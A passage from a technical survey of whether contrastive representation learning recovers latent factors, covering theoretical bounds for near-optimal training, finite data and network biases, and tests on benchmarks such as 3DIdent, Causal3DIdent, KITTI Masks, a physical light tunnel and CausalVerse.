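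The average effect is the hardest to estimate. In the stagehand's example, raising the object's hue by one unit raises the lamp's hue by 0.8, but a regression of one rotated coordinate on the other gives zero. Interventions can separate the two hues but do not determine their units, so Yao and colleagues require either a direct measurement of the latent variable, for example from a set of labelled pictures, or replacing the average effect with a quantity that does not depend on units, such as mutual information.

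## Limited data, imperfect training and the choice of network

Causal uses of a representation, and the theorems behind them, assume that the encoder is optimal. The proofs assume unlimited data, usually unlimited negatives, training that reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and a network flexible enough to express the solution. No real training run meets all of these assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

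### When the loss is only nearly optimal

Roeder and colleagues proved that if two models pick a candidate $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{f(x)^\top w(y)}$ and their probabilities are identical, then their representations are linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee that the representations are even approximately linearly related.

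They start with a model in which all the vectors $w(y)$ have the same length $\ell$, and each observation's representation is closest in direction to the vector of its correct candidate. For the second model, they permute the vectors among the candidates and move each observation's representation along with its correct candidate's vector, keeping the angle between the two. For each observation, both models then give the highest probability to the same candidate. As $\ell$ grows, that probability approaches one in both models, so their predictions converge, but the observations' representations do not change in either model.

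An example with four labels shows this. In the first model, the vectors for labels A, B, C and D have length $\ell$ and point east, north, west and south. Each picture's representation is the unit vector in its label's direction. The second model swaps the directions of B and C. For a picture of A, the models give different probabilities only to B and C, which are both unlikely. The first model makes B more likely than C, and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy from using the second model's probabilities when the first model's are correct. It is 0.13 for $\ell = 3$ and 0.00007 for $\ell = 12$. But for any $\ell$, the best linear map from one representation to the other explains only half of the variance.

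In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as $\ell$ rose from 3 to 18, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

The linear relation depends on the log-odds between all candidates, but the loss weights each candidate by its probability, so errors about unlikely candidates barely change it. In contrastive learning, this matters most when the two members of a positive pair are very similar, because many different geometries then give the positive nearly all the probability. When the members of a pair differ widely, many candidates are plausible, and mistakes about them raise the loss. Reizinger and colleagues' low scores at $\kappa = 50$ fit this pattern.

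Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two representations was only 0.55. This rearrangement looks like the permutation in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they were not close in distribution. The experiment shows that models with similar losses can have dissimilar representations, but it doesn't test the stronger claim that this can happen even when their predictions are nearly identical.

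### Measures of closeness that are strict enough

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between models that does control their representations. Choose a reference candidate $y_0$, and let $\psi(y; p)$ be the standard deviation, over observations, of the log-odds of $y$ against $y_0$ under model $p$. The main term of their distance is the largest value, over candidates, of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y; p)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi(y; p')}\right]},$$

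together with the same quantity for $y_0$ in the numerators. Further terms exchange the roles of observations and candidates and compare the values of $\psi$. Because the logarithms are not weighted by probability, unlikely candidates count as much as likely ones. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, then the representations differ by at most $2M\epsilon$ on a scale where 0 means that they match up to a suitable linear map.

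The bound is informative only if $\epsilon < 1/(2M)$, a threshold of 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.004 for 128. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them. In a simpler task with points in the plane, wider networks learned closer distributions by this measure and more similar representations. Training may therefore avoid the worst cases in practice, even though a low loss does not exclude them.

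A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses the root-mean-square difference between the two models' centred scores, $d_{\text{logit}}$. A small value guarantees a high canonical correlation. A small KL divergence does so only if every candidate has at least some probability $\tau$ under both models, in which case

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}.$$

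With 1,000 candidates, $\tau$ is at most 0.001 and the factor is at least 190,000. The KL divergence would have to be about 0.000005 to bring the right side down to 1.

One network, the student, can learn to imitate another, the teacher, by matching either its probabilities (by KL divergence) or its scores. On a synthetic task, students reached 99.9% accuracy with both methods, but their canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 when they matched probabilities and 0.999 when they matched scores. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.52 for probabilities and about 0.77 for scores, with nearly equal accuracy.

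These results compare networks with each other. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) contains a guarantee about the true factors, for a method that aligns partners and whitens the representation instead of using negatives. The factors are standard normal, and each has correlation $\rho$ with its partner. If the alignment error exceeds its minimum by at most $\delta$ and the covariance matrix of the representation is within $\epsilon$ of the identity, then for some orthogonal $Q$

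$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h(z) - Qz \rVert^2\right] \le D + (\epsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

We can derive the formula for $D$ by splitting any function of normal factors into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, all uncorrelated with each other. The part of degree $k$ has correlation $\rho^k$ between partners, so each unit of its variance adds $2(1 - \rho^k)$ to the alignment error. Replacing one unit of linear variance with nonlinear variance therefore raises the error by at least $2(\rho - \rho^2)$. If the error is $\delta$ above its minimum, at most $D$ units of variance can be nonlinear.

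For ten factors with $\rho = 0.9$, exact whitening and $\delta = 0.018$, the bound is 0.11 out of a total variance of 10. With $\rho = 0.99$ and the same $\delta$, the bound is 1.74, so near-optimal training again guarantees less when partners are almost identical.

### Small violations of the model

The assumptions about the data may also be slightly wrong. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study this for unpaired observations, where recovery has to rely on properties of the mixing function $g$. They assume that $g$ is close to a local isometry, a map that preserves small distances. They measure the deviation with $\Theta$, which averages how far the derivatives of $g$ and of its inverse are from a rotation.

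Suppose we select, among all models that reproduce the data, the one whose inverse is closest to a local isometry. The recovered factors then equal $Az + b$ plus an error of at most a constant times $\Theta$. The proof uses a theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials. If a map is close to a rotation near every point, even if that rotation could differ from point to point, then the map is close to a single rotation everywhere.

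If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, and meet some technical conditions, linear ICA recovers them individually with

$$\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2.$$

The square appears because adding an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\eta$ to a factor with variance 1 lowers its correlation with the original to $1/\sqrt{1 + \eta^2} \approx 1 - \eta^2/2$. An error of $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the correlation only to 0.995.

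Other identifiability theorems can fail abruptly when their assumptions are slightly violated. Polynomial mixing functions, for example, allow linear recovery of suitable factors, but polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, including one for which recovery is impossible. A recoverable case and an unrecoverable one can therefore produce almost identical data.

A renderer is probably not nearly isometric, because moving an object changes many more pixels than slightly changing its hue. Finding the most isometric model is also a hard optimisation problem. Contrastive learning allows almost any $g$, so errors in the assumed pair conditional are more relevant to it, and these results don't cover them. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) studies errors in the assumed structure and proves that blocks of factors remain exactly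 recoverable while the perturbation stays below a threshold. It also bounds the recovery error above that threshold.

### How much data is enough

Finite-sample results exist mainly for classifiers that contrast observations with an auxiliary variable. Lyu and Fu (2022) gave the first such result in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. The proof of the exact theorem uses derivatives of the optimal score, but a learned score that is accurate on average can still have very inaccurate derivatives. Their analysis therefore combines bounds on the classifier's error with numerical differentiation, which uses differences between the score's values at nearby points.

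Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, states a sharper result. To reach an MCC of at least $1 - \epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the required number of samples is of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of factors and $\Delta$ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes their distribution. Halving the error would take four times as much data.

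The formula is not yet a practical guide to sample size. In general, these classifiers recover each factor only up to an invertible warping, which lowers a linear correlation however much data there is. Jiang's experiments also do not show the predicted rate. A hundredfold increase in data should cut the error to a tenth, but the best exponent Jiang reports, −0.0014, corresponds to a reduction of 0.6%. Jiang attributes the gap to optimisation.

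For causal representations, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove finite-sample guarantees in *Beyond identifiability* for recovering the graph, the mixing matrix and the targets of unknown interventions. Each intervention may affect several variables, and the number of interventions needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of variables, whereas Squires and colleagues needed one per variable in the worst case. But Lee, Jin and Aragam's method is not contrastive, and it would apply to an encoder's outputs only if they were already close to linear in the factors.

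### Batch size, dimension and concentration

The number of negatives $M$ affects how much the network can learn from a batch, though not which scores are optimal. Let $I$ be the mutual information between partners, which is the average log-density ratio of a positive pair. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that no encoder can bring the InfoNCE loss below $\log(M+1) - I$. Zimmermann and colleagues' batches of 6,144 give $\log(M+1) \approx 8.7$. The table shows $I$ for three pair conditionals in ten dimensions.

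| Pair conditional | $I$ |
|---|---|
| Sphere, vMF with κ = 1 | 0.05 |
| Sphere, vMF with κ = 10 | 2.5 |
| Box with sides of 1, normal with standard deviation 0.05 (ignoring the walls) | 15.8 |

With $\kappa = 1$, the best possible encoder improves on guessing by only 0.05, which noise between batches can easily hide. With $\kappa = 10$, the improvement is fifty times as large. In the narrow box, the positive is typically so much more likely than any negative that the loss is close to zero once the encoder gets distances roughly right, leaving little gradient to correct the remaining distortion.

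Larger batches help in the box because they contain more scenes that resemble the anchor. But each factor adds 1.58 to $I$, so the batch size must grow almost fivefold with each extra factor to keep $\log(M+1)$ equal to $I$. Ten factors would require about seven million candidates. This may partly explain why Matthes and colleagues found that recovery worsened with more factors and narrower conditionals.

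On the sphere, extra dimensions have the opposite effect if $\kappa$ stays the same. At $\kappa = 10$, $I$ falls from 2.5 in ten dimensions to about 0.5 in a hundred, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and the same $\kappa$ pulls partners together less. Which values of $\kappa$ are useful therefore depends on the dimension and the batch size.

### Equal losses with unequal results

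Even minimising the loss exactly may not determine what the encoder learns. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that the augmentations and the value of the loss can't explain why contrastive representations are useful. They argue that an explanation must also include inductive biases, which are whatever makes a network and its training procedure favour some solutions over others.

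Their example uses lists of numbers that are each 1 or −1. The first few numbers determine a label. An augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. This alters only numbers that are irrelevant to the label, but it preserves their signs, which reveal the original list. An encoder can therefore recognise each example individually.

A good encoder can therefore be changed so that it gives the copies of each example the representations that belonged to the copies of another example, chosen at random. The loss stays the same, because copies of the same example are still as close as before and the overall distribution of representations is unchanged. But the labels are now scattered randomly among the representations, so if the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of examples, a linear classifier can do little better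 than chance.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, by construction | 4.939 | 100 |
| Shuffled, by construction | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss has the best accuracy. The linear encoder can't express the shuffled solution.

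Saunshi and colleagues measure accuracy rather than recovery of factors, but their results bear on recovery because a linear classifier does equally well on any two invertible linear functions of the same factors. Two encoders with equal loss but unequal accuracy therefore can't both be invertible linear functions of those factors. This doesn't contradict Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem, because if copies of different examples never coincide, the distribution of one copy given the other assigns zero probability to nearly all of the data, and the diversity condition fails.

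Photographs seem to be close to this situation. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of the same category an augmented copy came from. It was right for more than 99.5% of new copies, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. They also added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture so that copies of different pictures never coincided. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) then reached a much lower loss than a ResNet, but their classification accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet made no use of the extra pixels and classified as well as before.

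### What a network can separate

HaoChen and Ma (2022) prove a formal version of this observation in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. Their loss adds the squared distance between partners' outputs to a penalty that keeps the outputs uncorrelated with equal variance. They assume that the network can separate the data into $m$ clusters but can't split any cluster further without separating many partners. The data may contain far more than $m$ clusters, as long as the network can't represent the finer divisions. Under these assumptions, a linear classifier on the $m$ outputs of an encoder that minimises the loss can accurately predict any labels that are constant within each cluster.

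In a variant of Saunshi and colleagues' example, a linear encoder needs only one output for each of the $s$ unchanged numbers. With $s$ outputs, its minimiser is a rotation or reflection of those numbers, so restricting the encoder to be linear produces linear recovery where the pairs alone would not. An unrestricted encoder can attain the same minimum and still fail to predict the labels with up to $2^{d-1}$ outputs, where $d$ is the length of the list (more than half a million outputs for $d = 20$).

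HaoChen and Ma also measured how well real networks could separate CIFAR-10 test images into $m$ groups without separating partners. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of about 2 means that partners are no more alike than unrelated images. ResNet-18 scored 0.13 for ten groups and 0.52 for 300, and a vision transformer scored 0.07 and 0.39. The score averages over $m$ directions, starting with the best, so it would tend to rise with $m$ for any network. The size of the score at 300 groups is more informative than the rise, because an encoder that could recognise every image would score near 0. But Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the indices of 5,000 images, and it learned to recognise them. The limit therefore seems to come partly from how well training generalises to new images, not only from what the architecture can represent.

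Architecture and recovery theorems compete as explanations where their predictions differ. If the theorems' conditions held, every sufficiently flexible network would learn the factors up to a linear map, so the choice of network would hardly matter. Saunshi and colleagues found that different networks behaved similarly with the full set of augmentations but differently without random crops. Zaliaduonis and colleagues treat the two explanations as complementary, with the network compensating for what the pairs leave undetermined. In the extreme case, they build the encoder as an inverse of the generator.

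A bias towards simple maps helps only if the true map is simple. Buchholz and Schölkopf trained a variational autoencoder on two normally distributed factors that a mixing function had rotated by an angle that depended on their distance from the origin. They started training at the correct solution, but the network moved away from it and learned an ordinary rotation of the data.

### The layer that users keep

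InfoNCE theorems describe the output of SimCLR's projection head, but users keep the layer below it, which Chen and colleagues found gives better classification. Suppose the theorem's conditions hold and the head's output is exactly $Rz$. If the retained representation is $r$ and the head is $k$, we know only that $k(r) = Rz$. With one standard normal factor, the retained layer could contain $z^3$ and the head could take the cube root. A linear regression would then recover the factor with an R² of 1 from the head's output but only 0.6 from the retained layer.

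The retained layer may also contain information that the head ignores, as Sevetlidis showed for classifiers. Appending a learned description of the augmentation made a classifier's representation much more sensitive to augmentations, with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations for horizontal flips on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 for crops on STL-10, another image collection. After contrastive training, this extra information can be useful because it may include factors that the loss encourages the head's output to drop.

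Nelson and colleagues' theorem about middle layers partly avoids the problem, but only if the head preserves distances very closely. The factor $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$ in their error bound is already 0.14 if the head changes small distances by up to 1%, and 0.46 at 10%. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to test, but cite evidence that common forms of regularisation push networks towards it. Ordinary projection heads have no such constraint. The theorem also guarantees only that networks agree with each other, not that they recover the true factors.

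## Recovery measured on images and physical systems

Experiments are needed to show how much these imperfections impair recovery in practice. No one has surveyed how often contrastive learning recovers latent factors, and no one could do so for ordinary photographs, because the factors behind them are unknown. The evidence comes from a few tests on data whose factors researchers chose or measured.

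3DIdent, which has ten factors, is one of the earliest image datasets used to measure recovery. Zimmermann and colleagues used it along with KITTI Masks, a collection of pedestrian outlines from videos filmed from a car. Causal3DIdent, by von Kügelgen and colleagues, extends 3DIdent to several kinds of object and lets the factors depend on each other. *CausalVerse* contains realistic simulated images and videos from 24 scenes. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on photographs of a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured lamp and two rotating polarizers.

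The table lists the main results. A linear R² measures linear recovery, whereas a nonlinear R² shows only that the representation contains the information.

| Data and method | What the training contrasts | Do the assumptions hold? | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DIdent, outputs in a box | Scenes sampled near the anchor | Nearly | 0.967 (linear) | 0.983 |
| 3DIdent, outputs on a sphere | Scenes sampled near the anchor | No, the factors fill a box | 0.657 (linear) | 0.424 |
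| 3DIdent, outputs on a sphere | SimCLR augmentations | No | 0.455 (linear) | 0.463 |
| KITTI Masks, Laplace loss | Neighbouring video frames | Roughly | – | 0.741 to 0.809 |
| Causal3DIdent, InfoNCE | Augmentations | No | 0.31 (linear) | – |
| Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE | Augmentations | No | 0.34 (linear) | – |
| Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE | Factors changed before rendering | In part | 0.38 (linear) | – |
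| Light tunnel, real photographs | Ordinary and intervened scenes | Yes, except for noise | – | 0.285 |
| Light tunnel, simulated images | Ordinary and intervened scenes | Mostly | – | 0.891 |
| CausalVerse, ball on a slope (Li and colleagues) | Two views of one image | Not guaranteed | 0.94 (linear or nonlinear) | 0.62 |
| CausalVerse, robot videos (Li and colleagues) | Next frame and other frames | Not guaranteed | 0.92 (linear or nonlinear) | 0.36 |
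| CausalVerse, robot videos (Sandilya and colleagues) | Observations at different times | Not guaranteed | 1.000 (nonlinear) | 0.679 |

### 3DIdent and the shape of the output space

To make a partner for a scene, Zimmermann and colleagues drew new factors from a normal distribution around the scene's own factors, then picked the closest match among the 250,000 rendered scenes. Because these scenes cover the ten-dimensional factor space sparsely, even the closest one typically differs from the draw by about 8% of the range in each factor. The actual distribution of partners given a scene was therefore a blurred version of the intended one.

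The encoder, a ResNet-18, was scored on 25,000 held-out pictures. With its outputs confined to a box, it reached a linear R² of 0.967. Training directly on the true factors gave 0.987, so contrastive learning came close to the practical limit. It did so even though the renderer mixes the factors much more nonlinearly than the small random network used in the simulations. A linear regression on the raw pixels had an R² of only 0.05, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 on the simulations' raw observations.

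As in the simulations with normal pairs, MCC depended on whether the outputs were confined to the box. It was 0.983 with the box and 0.549 without it, while R² stayed at 0.964. Drawing the partners from a Laplace distribution while using the loss for a normal one made no difference, with an R² of 0.969. This is weak evidence of robustness because the search for the closest scene probably obscured much of the difference between the two distributions.

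Ordinary contrastive learning gives its representations a fixed length, which confines them to a sphere. With this constraint, R² fell to 0.657 on the same pairs. The representation can't be an affine function of the factors here, because changing the object's hue alone would then move the representation along a straight line, and a sphere contains no straight lines. The simulations with spherical outputs avoided this problem because their factors also lay on a sphere.

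Replacing the sampled pairs with SimCLR's augmentations lowered R² further, to 0.455. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a greater mismatch between the conditional distribution of pairs that augmentations produce and the one the loss assumes. The shape of the output space made a larger difference to R² (0.31) than the switch to augmentations (0.20). They tested augmentations only with spherical outputs, so we don't know how well they would work with a box.

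### Pedestrian outlines from real video

The pairs in KITTI Masks come from real video rather than being generated from a formula. Each pair consists of two nearby frames, reduced to the outline of a pedestrian. Earlier work on the dataset found that changes between nearby frames are sparse, meaning that most factors barely change and a few change a lot. A Laplace distribution describes such changes better than a normal one, so, according to the theory, a loss based on it should work better.

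Zimmermann and colleagues compared both losses with SlowVAE, an autoencoder that also assumes Laplace-distributed changes and had the best previous results. The table gives the MCC, averaged over ten runs, for two average gaps between paired frames.

| Method | Outputs | MCC, 0.05 seconds apart | MCC, 0.15 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, Laplace | Unbounded | 0.771 | 0.794 |
| Contrastive, Laplace | Box | 0.741 | 0.809 |
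| Contrastive, normal | Unbounded | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| Contrastive, normal | Box | 0.599 | 0.684 |
| SlowVAE | Unbounded | 0.661 | 0.796 |

The Laplace loss did better in every case, as predicted. SlowVAE did just as well with the longer gap but fell behind when the frames were very similar. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that SlowVAE's decoder was not expressive enough.

These figures are weak evidence about linear recovery under the normal loss, because an encoder that only rotated the factors would also have a low MCC. For the Laplace loss, they imply an average R² of at least 0.59 where the MCC is 0.771 and at least 0.65 where it is 0.809. A regression on all coordinates explains at least as much of a factor's variance as the best single coordinate does, so the average R² cannot be lower than the square of the MCC. The pairs are natural, but outlines are far simpler than photographs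 because they have no colour, texture or lighting.

### What each augmentation preserves

Von Kügelgen and colleagues made Causal3DIdent to study which factors common augmentations preserve as content and which they discard as style. The dataset has seven object classes and ten continuous factors. Rusak and colleagues later used it to compare InfoNCE with AnInfoNCE, their loss with a learned weight for each factor. They made pairs either by augmenting an image or by changing the factors and rendering a new image. The table gives the object classification accuracy, then the linear and nonlinear R² for the ten factors.

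| Source of the pairs | InfoNCE: class | Linear | Nonlinear | AnInfoNCE: class | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several augmentations together | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Small and large crops | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Large crops only | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Rotated pictures | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
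| Colour jitter | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| New factors, rendered | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| New position, rendered | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| New rotation, rendered | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| New hues, rendered | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

Cropping never changes an object's class, so class is content under von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition. But when the crops could be very small, InfoNCE classified objects with 14% accuracy, the same as guessing among seven equally common classes. A likely reason is the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues found in photographs. With colour jitter, which removes that shortcut, the accuracy was 90%.

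An augmentation can also differ from the change in factors it resembles. A crop shifts the object within the frame, but moving the object in the scene and rendering it again gave perfect classification. The crop also magnifies the object, cuts off parts of it and removes some of the ground. The usual description of a crop as a change of position is therefore misleading, at least for these pictures. (The R² scores are averages over all ten factors, so they don't show which factors each augmentation preserved.)

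### Retained but warped

When Rusak and colleagues changed the factors before rendering, AnInfoNCE had a nonlinear R² of 0.94 but a linear R² of only 0.38. The nonlinear score comes from kernel ridge regression, which can fit smooth curves. The representation therefore contained almost all the information about the ten factors but encoded it nonlinearly.

A single factor is enough to show how this can happen. Let an angle be uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and let the encoder output its sine and cosine. The two outputs determine the angle, so a flexible regression recovers it almost perfectly, except near the point where $-\pi$ meets $\pi$. A linear regression can use only the sine, because the cosine is uncorrelated with the angle, and its R² is

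$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta, \sin\theta)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\sin\theta)} = \frac{1}{(\pi^2/3)(1/2)} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

More bending would lower the score further.

InfoNCE failed in a different way on the same kind of pairs. Its nonlinear R² was 0.24, barely above its linear R² of 0.20, so it had discarded most of the information. Both losses still allowed perfect classification of the object, so accuracy on one label is weak evidence that a model has recovered the other factors.

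The theorem behind AnInfoNCE guarantees a linear map, and a linear R² of 0.38 is far from one. However, the theorem assumes that the factors are uniform on a sphere, and those of Causal3DIdent are not. The same distortion may have occurred on 3DIdent, where mapping factors from a box onto a sphere reduced R² from 0.967 to 0.657. Training with outputs restricted to a box would test this explanation.

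The warping matters little if the user can train a nonlinear readout, but a lot if the application relies on linearity or distances. A high nonlinear R² is also weak evidence for contrastive theory in particular, because any encoder that compresses images without losing the factors would achieve one.

### Recovering more and classifying worse

Rusak and colleagues could not measure recovery directly on photographs, so they tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the representation whether a picture had been turned grey or had its brightness, contrast, hue or saturation changed. It should be able to if the representation retains style. Chance accuracy is 50%. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the five changes, with accuracy on ordinary classification. "Encoder" is the layer that users keep, and "head" is the output of the projection head, which the theorems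 describe.

| Dataset and layer | Loss | Category accuracy (%) | Augmentation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, encoder | InfoNCE | 90.9 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, encoder | AnInfoNCE | 88.4 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10, encoder | AnInfoNCE, free length | 83.2 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet, encoder | InfoNCE | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet, encoder | AnInfoNCE | 59.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet, head | InfoNCE | 57.7 | 53.0 |
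| ImageNet, head | AnInfoNCE | 26.7 | 57.1 |

AnInfoNCE retained more style information in every comparison but classified images less accurately. On ImageNet, accuracy in predicting categories from the projection head's output fell by 31 percentage points, while accuracy in predicting augmentations rose by only four.

Retaining more factors should not by itself make classification harder, because a linear classifier can give unwanted coordinates a weight of zero. The drop suggests that AnInfoNCE also represented the categories less clearly.

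Rusak and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off by repeating their experiment on handwritten digits with the same network and training procedure, but using cropped and blurred digits as pairs. The trade-off appeared with these pairs, though it had not with pairs sampled in latent space. AnInfoNCE reached a higher linear R² than InfoNCE (0.44 versus 0.34) but a lower classification accuracy (94% versus 97%).

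They also encoded augmented digits with an autoencoder to see how augmentations change the factors. The augmented versions of a digit did not follow a single bell curve around it, and sometimes formed two separate clusters. No setting of AnInfoNCE's weights can describe such a distribution.

The trade-off between recovery and classification accuracy disappeared on Causal3DIdent when the researchers used one augmentation at a time. With colour jitter alone, AnInfoNCE beat InfoNCE on classification (0.98 against 0.90) as well as on recovery. The researchers suspect that a combination of augmentations needs something more complex than one weight per factor. On CIFAR-10, however, training with colour jitter alone reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%, so using a single augmentation is not a solution for photographs.

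### A tunnel with a lamp and two polarizers

A renderer computes images from their factors without the noise that any real camera adds. The light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues is a real physical system, but it is simple and its factors are known. It has a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarizing filters on rotating frames and sensors that measure the light at several points. A computer sets five numbers: the brightness of each colour and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the two polarizers.

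The optics are well understood. By Malus's law, the light that reaches the camera is proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

where the small constant $\beta_0$ is there because crossed polarizers still let a little light through. Apart from overexposure in the middle of the picture, pixel values are roughly linear in the lamp's settings. The frames of the polarizers also reflect some light, which forms a halo around the edge of the picture and reveals the individual angles. A network trained on the true settings could recover all five from new photographs, so the pictures contain the necessary information.

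For comparison, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the camera. It turns the same five settings into similar, noise-free pictures.

They then tested Buchholz and colleagues' interventional method, which trains classifiers to tell ordinary observations from those made under an intervention. To satisfy the method's assumptions, they drew the five settings from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. They took 10,000 photographs in each of six conditions, one ordinary and five in which an intervention shifted the mean of one setting.

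| Pictures | MCC | Errors in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

On the simulated pictures the method worked fairly well. On the real ones it failed, and each of its five runs produced a very different graph. Mixing alone probably doesn't account for the low score. If an encoder merely rotated five independent factors of equal variance, its MCC could not be below $1/\sqrt 5 \approx 0.45$. (The settings here were correlated, which can lower the limit somewhat.)

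Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. The lamp dims its LEDs by switching them on and off 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the camera's exposure, and the sensors also add noise. The polarizers change the strength of this noise relative to the signal, so it can't be modeled as a fixed amount added to each picture. The method has to detect how an intervention shifts hidden variables, and noise may make that too hard.

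This explanation is plausible, but the simulator differs from the camera in more than noise. A small neural network generated the simulated pictures, and it may have smoothed away other details that are hard to invert. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would distinguish the two explanations.

### Two angles and one brightness

Gamella and colleagues also tested the multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues, which aligns separate encoders on the factors that several observations share. They gave the method four kinds of observation:

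- the photograph, which depends on all five settings
- the lamp's electric current and the readings of the first two light sensors, which depend only on the three colours
- a sensor for the first polarizer's angle
- a sensor for the second polarizer's angle

Comparing the photograph with the second kind of observation recovered the three colours, as expected, even though different lamp settings can give similar readings there. The method failed to separate the two angles, although comparing the photograph with an angle sensor should recover that sensor's angle. This task looks easier than recovering the colours, since the sensor's reading is almost exactly a linear function of the angle. The sensors' encoders learned to pass their readings on, but the photograph's encoder did not learn the matching angle.

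Malus's law suggests why, since the amount of light that gets through depends only on the difference between the polarizers' angles. Polarizers at 30 and 10 degrees let through as much light as polarizers at 60 and 40 degrees. The brightness of the picture therefore contains no information about either angle separately, and the encoder has to find the faint halo at the edge. The colours are easy to find because the picture stores red, green and blue in separate channels. Gamella and colleagues conjecture a similar explanation.

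This result doesn't contradict the method's theorem. An encoder that used the halo would have a lower loss, and a network with the same architecture learned to use it when trained on the true settings. Noise was not the main obstacle, because the method did no better on simulated pictures. Training seems to have stopped at a poor solution, although Gamella and colleagues can't rule out the choice of architecture or the amount of data as causes. The scores came from a nonlinear regression, so even high scores would not have shown linear recovery.

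CITRIS, the third method tested, learns from sequences with known intervention targets and is not contrastive. It failed on both real and simulated images.

### What the light tunnel can test

A computer set the lamp's colours and the polarizers' angles according to a causal graph that Gamella and colleagues specified. The lamp's colour has no physical effect on the polarizers' angles in the tunnel. The benchmark therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether causes in nature follow linear equations with Gaussian noise.

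They also stress that only failure is informative. A method meant for many kinds of data should work on such a simple system, but success would not guarantee that it works elsewhere. A better implementation might still succeed where one failed, since they found that preprocessing, architecture and training procedure drastically affected some of the methods. To rule out simple mistakes, they first reproduced experiments from the original papers, searched over many training settings and asked the original researchers for help.

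### CausalVerse and its several R² scores

The images and videos in *CausalVerse* look much more realistic than those in 3DIdent. Its scenes include a ball on a slope, a cylinder that compresses a spring, a beam of refracted light and robots at work, and they have between three and about a hundred latent variables. The benchmark defines R² with a regression that may be linear or nonlinear, so a high score does not establish linear recovery.

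The first results, from 2025, include a general contrastive method and the multi-view method of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

| Scene | Contrastive: MCC | R² | Multi-view: MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a slope | 0.285 | 0.960 | 0.411 | 0.966 |
| Cylinder and spring | 0.634 | 0.992 | 0.452 | 0.784 |
| Refracted light | 0.377 | 0.968 | 0.336 | 0.784 |

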